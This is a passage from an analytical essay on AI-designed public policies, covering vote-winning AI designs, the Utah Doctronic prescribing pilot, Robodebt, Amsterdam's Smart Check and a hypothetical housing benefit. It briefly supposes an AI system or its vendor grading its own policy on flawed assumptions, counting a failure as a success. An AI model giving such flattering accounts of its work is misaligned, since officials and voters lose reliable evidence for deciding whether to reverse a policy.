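In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI system's rule and ten under one of three rival rules, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. The table shows how each rival rule would divide the fund if the rich player put in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund would then grow from 11 coins to 17.6.

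| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI system's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It also beat human designers, with 63.3 percent of new players preferring the AI system's rule. The designers were 61 former players whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. The AI system's rule did least well against the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups, where its 47.4 percent of the vote was too close to half to show a preference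 either way.

Like Stockholm's voters, the players tried each option before choosing. But the game took less than half an hour, which was too short for them to build anything that depended on a rule. The experiment therefore measures how popular an AI-designed rule can be, but doesn't show how hard people would fight to keep it. To study that, researchers could have some groups play under the AI system's rule for much longer and see whether they were less willing than other groups to give it up for an equally good one.

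Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections to the training objective. They also reject "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop ideas, and would leave elected representatives to decide whether to carry them out.

### From winning votes to keeping them

A policy design that wins votes also tends to create a majority that would lose from its repeal. Suppose a town of 100 households asks an AI system to choose between two benefits, and every household votes according to its own gain or loss.

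| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Households that gain | 20, by $5,000 each | 60, by $700 each |
| Households that lose | 80, by $500 each | 40, by $800 each |
| Net gain to the town | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Votes to adopt it | 20 | 60 |
| Votes to keep it at renewal | 20 | 60 |

A system trained to win votes would choose B, although A is worth six times as much to the town. When B comes up for renewal, the 60 households that gained from it would each lose $700 if it ended. The same $700 gains that get B adopted also protect it later, so nobody has to plan for it to last.

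This is an inference from the voting objective, and no experiment has tested it. Politicians also look for policies that please a majority, but an AI system with good data might do so more precisely, because it could forecast the effect on each household instead of on broad groups such as pensioners or homeowners.

The game also suggests that winning a majority with payouts works badly when the minority can take its money elsewhere, as high earners and landlords sometimes can. The researchers trained a second designer on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, this designer paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had three quarters of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2 percent of people preferred the original rule.

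The objective matters more than the use of an AI system to pursue it. If the town had asked for the largest total gain, the system would have chosen A, which 80 households would be glad to end. A government that wants to keep its policies reversible should therefore publish the objective it gave the system, so that voters can see whether it included popularity.

### Who can check the results

People who can't follow the reasoning behind a policy will probably judge it by what it does for them. After a trial they know their own payments, and in Fernandez and Rodrik's model that knowledge is what changes votes. But they learn little from their payments about costs that fall on other people or arrive later. Someone who receives $100 a month from a bad program has as much reason to defend it as someone who receives $100 a month from a good one.

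Legislators may not do much better. Kingsland's council passed an ordinance that referred to a zone the city didn't have. The law professor Cary Coglianese told McQue that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of what AI produces. Disclosing the use of AI would at least give them a reason to look harder. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* approves of how Rosário used ChatGPT in Porto Alegre but argues that the other councillors should have known about it before they voted.

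Few voters can check a pension formula that civil servants wrote, either, but the civil servants can usually explain their choices, and experts outside the government can argue with them. An AI system's design can be just as open to criticism if it is simple enough. The sharing rule in the game, for example, fits on a chart. The problem is greatest for designs with so many interacting parts that outside experts can't work out what changing one would do.

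The same AI system, or the company that sells it, might also evaluate the policy. If the system designed a benefit on the assumption that most recipients would find work within a year, and evaluated it on the same assumption, it could count a failure as a success. The economist James Broughel (2026) argues more broadly, in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications for their decisions without improving the decisions.

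Utah's test of AI prescribing is a useful analogy, although the AI system there applies medical guidelines and doesn't make policy. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Oversight loosens in three phases. At first a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then reviews each one soon afterwards, and finally checks only a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the threshold for relaxing the checks at 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, and the final sample at about 10 percent.

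In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, doctors would disagree with about 65, and a 10 percent sample would include only six or seven of those disagreements. The disagreements so far seem to have been mild, with none rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk in the state's early update. But the doctors who made these judgments worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun its own review.

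Utah has less evidence on whether patients benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that officials will measure most outcomes in the later phases, once they know more about safety. This order is reasonable for protecting patients, but it means the best evidence on benefits will arrive after more patients and pharmacies have come to rely on the service, when the policy may be harder to reverse.

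On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. State officials refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every decision and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed the agreement for 12 months, so the state will have to decide around January 2027 whether to continue. That decision will concern AI in administration, but it will be an early test of whether officials can stop such a pilot after a year.

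### Whether staff can still run an alternative

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can come to depend on automation, although officials designed it and it did not use AI. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the scheme often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income, and demand money back.

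The automated system sent out roughly 20,000 notices in a week, about the number of mismatches staff had previously investigated in a year. Complaints were widespread by early 2017, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it was losing in court. It agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts. In 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as unlawful and reported that government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014 about averaging.

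Robodebt had almost no constituency among the public. Its defenders were ministers and senior officials, who had budgeted on recovering well over A$1 billion. Going back to the old method would have meant hiring many more investigators or giving up most of that money. An AI-designed policy with projected savings could create the same kind of elite feedback, even if no voter wants to keep it.

Amsterdam found it much easier to abandon Smart Check, a system it built to score welfare applications and pick out the ones that caseworkers should investigate for mistakes or fraud. The city spent several years and hundreds of thousands of euros on making the system fair. In a three-month pilot in 2023, Smart Check flagged more people but was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look, and a new pattern of bias appeared. The city dropped it later that year despite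 the money spent, perhaps because the pilot's results were clear and nobody's budget relied on the system. Caseworkers had kept handling applications throughout, so the old method still worked, and no resident lost any money.

When an AI system designs a policy, staff might lose the ability to design one themselves. They would need to know how to set benefit rates, forecast costs and write a replacement, as well as how to process claims. How much this matters probably depends on whether the government uses the AI system once or continuously. If the system produces a table of benefit amounts, clerks can pay them for years without consulting it again. If it resets the amounts every month, the government can't even phase the benefit out without the system or someone who can reproduce its calculations.

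### What the vendor gains

A company that supplies a policy's design has reasons to want the contract to continue. Virginia's experience suggests how quickly a supplier can get established, although the state hired its supplier to review existing regulations rather than design policy. Vulcan Technologies was less than a year old when Virginia hired it to find regulations to cut. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) explains that the company's AI compares regulations with the laws behind them, so it might flag an agency that charges a $300 fine where the law sets $200.

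The pilot cost $150,000 and ran from 1 May to 1 August 2025, according to Reason. In July, before the pilot ended, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered state agencies to respond to the AI-generated analysis. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Vulcan Technologies*, soon advertised that "Virginia Required Our Product by Law". When VPM News (2025) contacted environmental groups, housing groups and several Democratic lawmakers, all indicated that they weren't following the effort.

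There is no evidence that Vulcan lobbied to keep a policy in place, and the contract was tiny for a state government. A vendor may also prefer change to stability. One paid for each new design earns more if the government keeps replacing its policies, while one paid a monthly fee to run a benefit loses money when the benefit ends. Governments can therefore influence what a vendor will defend by how they pay it.

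Vendors may also care about the content of the rules. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who uses AI tools, told McQue that she worried about AI companies shaping the output of models that people use to draft laws. In Kingsland, ChatGPT wrote limits on data centres, and its maker, OpenAI, needs data centres to run it. There is no evidence that OpenAI's interest affected the text, but the council did not know ChatGPT had written it, so it had no reason to check.

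### Why AI might make policies easier to end

AI could also weaken several of the forces that keep policies in place. For example, opponents of a policy often lack a replacement. An AI system can quickly draft one and estimate who would gain and lose from it, though this would not have settled the Republicans' disagreements in 2017.

Compensation could become cheaper too. Suppose ending a benefit would affect 10,000 households, but only 1,500 of them have signed leases they couldn't afford without it. Paying every household $2,000 would cost $20 million, while paying only those 1,500 would cost $3 million. The government would need detailed records to identify them, and some households would wrongly miss out.

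A government could even ask for a design that is easy to end. Suppose one design is worth $12 million a year and would cost $30 million to undo, while another is worth $10 million a year and would cost $5 million to undo. Each would run for a two-year trial and for eight more years if the government renewed it. If *q* is the probability that the policy ends after the trial, the expected value in millions of dollars is:

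- First design: 24 + 96(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 120 − 126*q*
- Second design: 20 + 80(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 100 − 85*q*

The second design is better when *q* is above about 0.49. An AI system instructed only to produce the largest yearly gain would choose the first design, however likely the policy was to end. Human designers could make the same comparison, but AI may make it practical to estimate exit costs for dozens of possible designs.

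Evaluation should also get cheaper, since AI can analyse payment records, rents and employment data as they come in. Critics of the policy could use AI to examine the design and challenge the official results. But more analysis can't replace a comparison group, which doesn't exist if everyone received the benefit on the same day.

People might be less attached to a policy if they know an AI system designed it. The president of Porto Alegre's council at first called Rosário's ordinance a "dangerous precedent", and an opposition party could campaign against policies designed by AI. Politicians might also find it easier to end a policy if they could blame the AI system instead of admitting their own mistake. Both effects are speculative. Many recipients won't know who designed a benefit, just as many Americans with subsidised mortgages don't think of themselves as using a government program,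 and they may not care as long as they get the money. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of a benefit's recipients that an AI system had designed it, then asking all of them whether they would keep it.

### A two-year housing benefit

An imagined city of 100,000 households, 80,000 of them renters, has a simple housing benefit that pays $200 a month to the 12,000 poorest renters. An AI system designs a replacement that pays $250 a month to those 12,000 and to 18,000 more, at a total cost of $90 million a year. It selects households using a formula based on income, rent and neighbourhood, and few residents could say why the formula includes one household and leaves out the next. The council adopts the new benefit for two years, after which the old one returns unless the council votes to renew the replacement.

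The city asked the AI system to reduce hardship, and the resulting benefit goes to 30 percent of the city's households. If the city had instead asked for a benefit that would win a referendum, the system might have spread the same $90 million over 51,000 households, at about $147 a month each. Recipients would then have been a majority of the city's households when the council considered renewal.

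During the first year, 6,000 recipients move to homes they could not have afforded before. Landlords notice that many tenants have more money, and rents rise by 8 percent, compared with 5 percent in similar cities nearby. On a typical rent of $1,500, the extra three percentage points come to $45 a month. The table leaves out taxes, which have to rise by $61.2 million a year to pay for the more generous benefit.

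| Renters | Households | Change in benefit per month | Extra rent per month | Net effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the old benefit | 12,000 | +$50 | $45 | +$5 |
| New recipients | 18,000 | +$250 | $45 | +$205 |
| Other renters | 50,000 | None | $45 | −$45 |

The 12,000 poorest renters are only $5 a month better off, but they see $50 more in each payment. If they judge the policy by the larger payment, they will want to keep it. The other renters see their rent go up and have no obvious reason to connect the increase with a benefit they don't receive. Landlords collect an extra $43.2 million a year and probably know where it comes from.

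After 18 months, the company that supplied the AI system reports that rents would have risen by 8 percent anyway, as its model had forecast before the launch. An independent evaluator compares the city with its neighbours and finds that rents rose three points more there. The comparison is imperfect, because a large employer might have moved to the city during the same period, but it doesn't depend on the designers' forecast. When the council adopted the benefit, it said it would consider the policy a failure if rents rose over two points more than in the comparison cities. The policy has failed that test, but the council would have had no reason to think so from the company's report alone.

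The council votes after 21 months, separately from the budget. It can end the benefit without great harm only if the following things are true by then:

- The housing office still has the staff, records and software to pay the old benefit from the first day after the new one stops.
- The city owns the formula and the payment data, so it can work out who will lose money and wind the benefit down even if the supplier refuses to help.
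- The supplier's fee doesn't depend on renewal.
- The city has set aside money for a gradual end. For the 18,000 households with no old benefit to return to, payments could fall to $200, $150, $100 and $50 over four months. That would cost $500 per household, or $9 million in all.
- The 6,000 households that moved knew the end date, and most have leases that let them leave if the benefit stops.

Even then, ending the benefit won't put the city back where it started. Rents may take years to fall back, and until they do, the 12,000 poorest renters will have their old $200 and a higher rent. The council also has to face the landlords and 30,000 households that are about to lose money. Publishing the independent report would help, because the 50,000 other renters would learn what the policy has been costing them.

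If the housing office had instead saved money in the first year by scrapping the old software and letting the old staff go, a vote against renewal would leave the 12,000 poorest renters with no housing benefit the following month. Even councillors who were sure that the policy had failed would have a good reason to vote to renew it.
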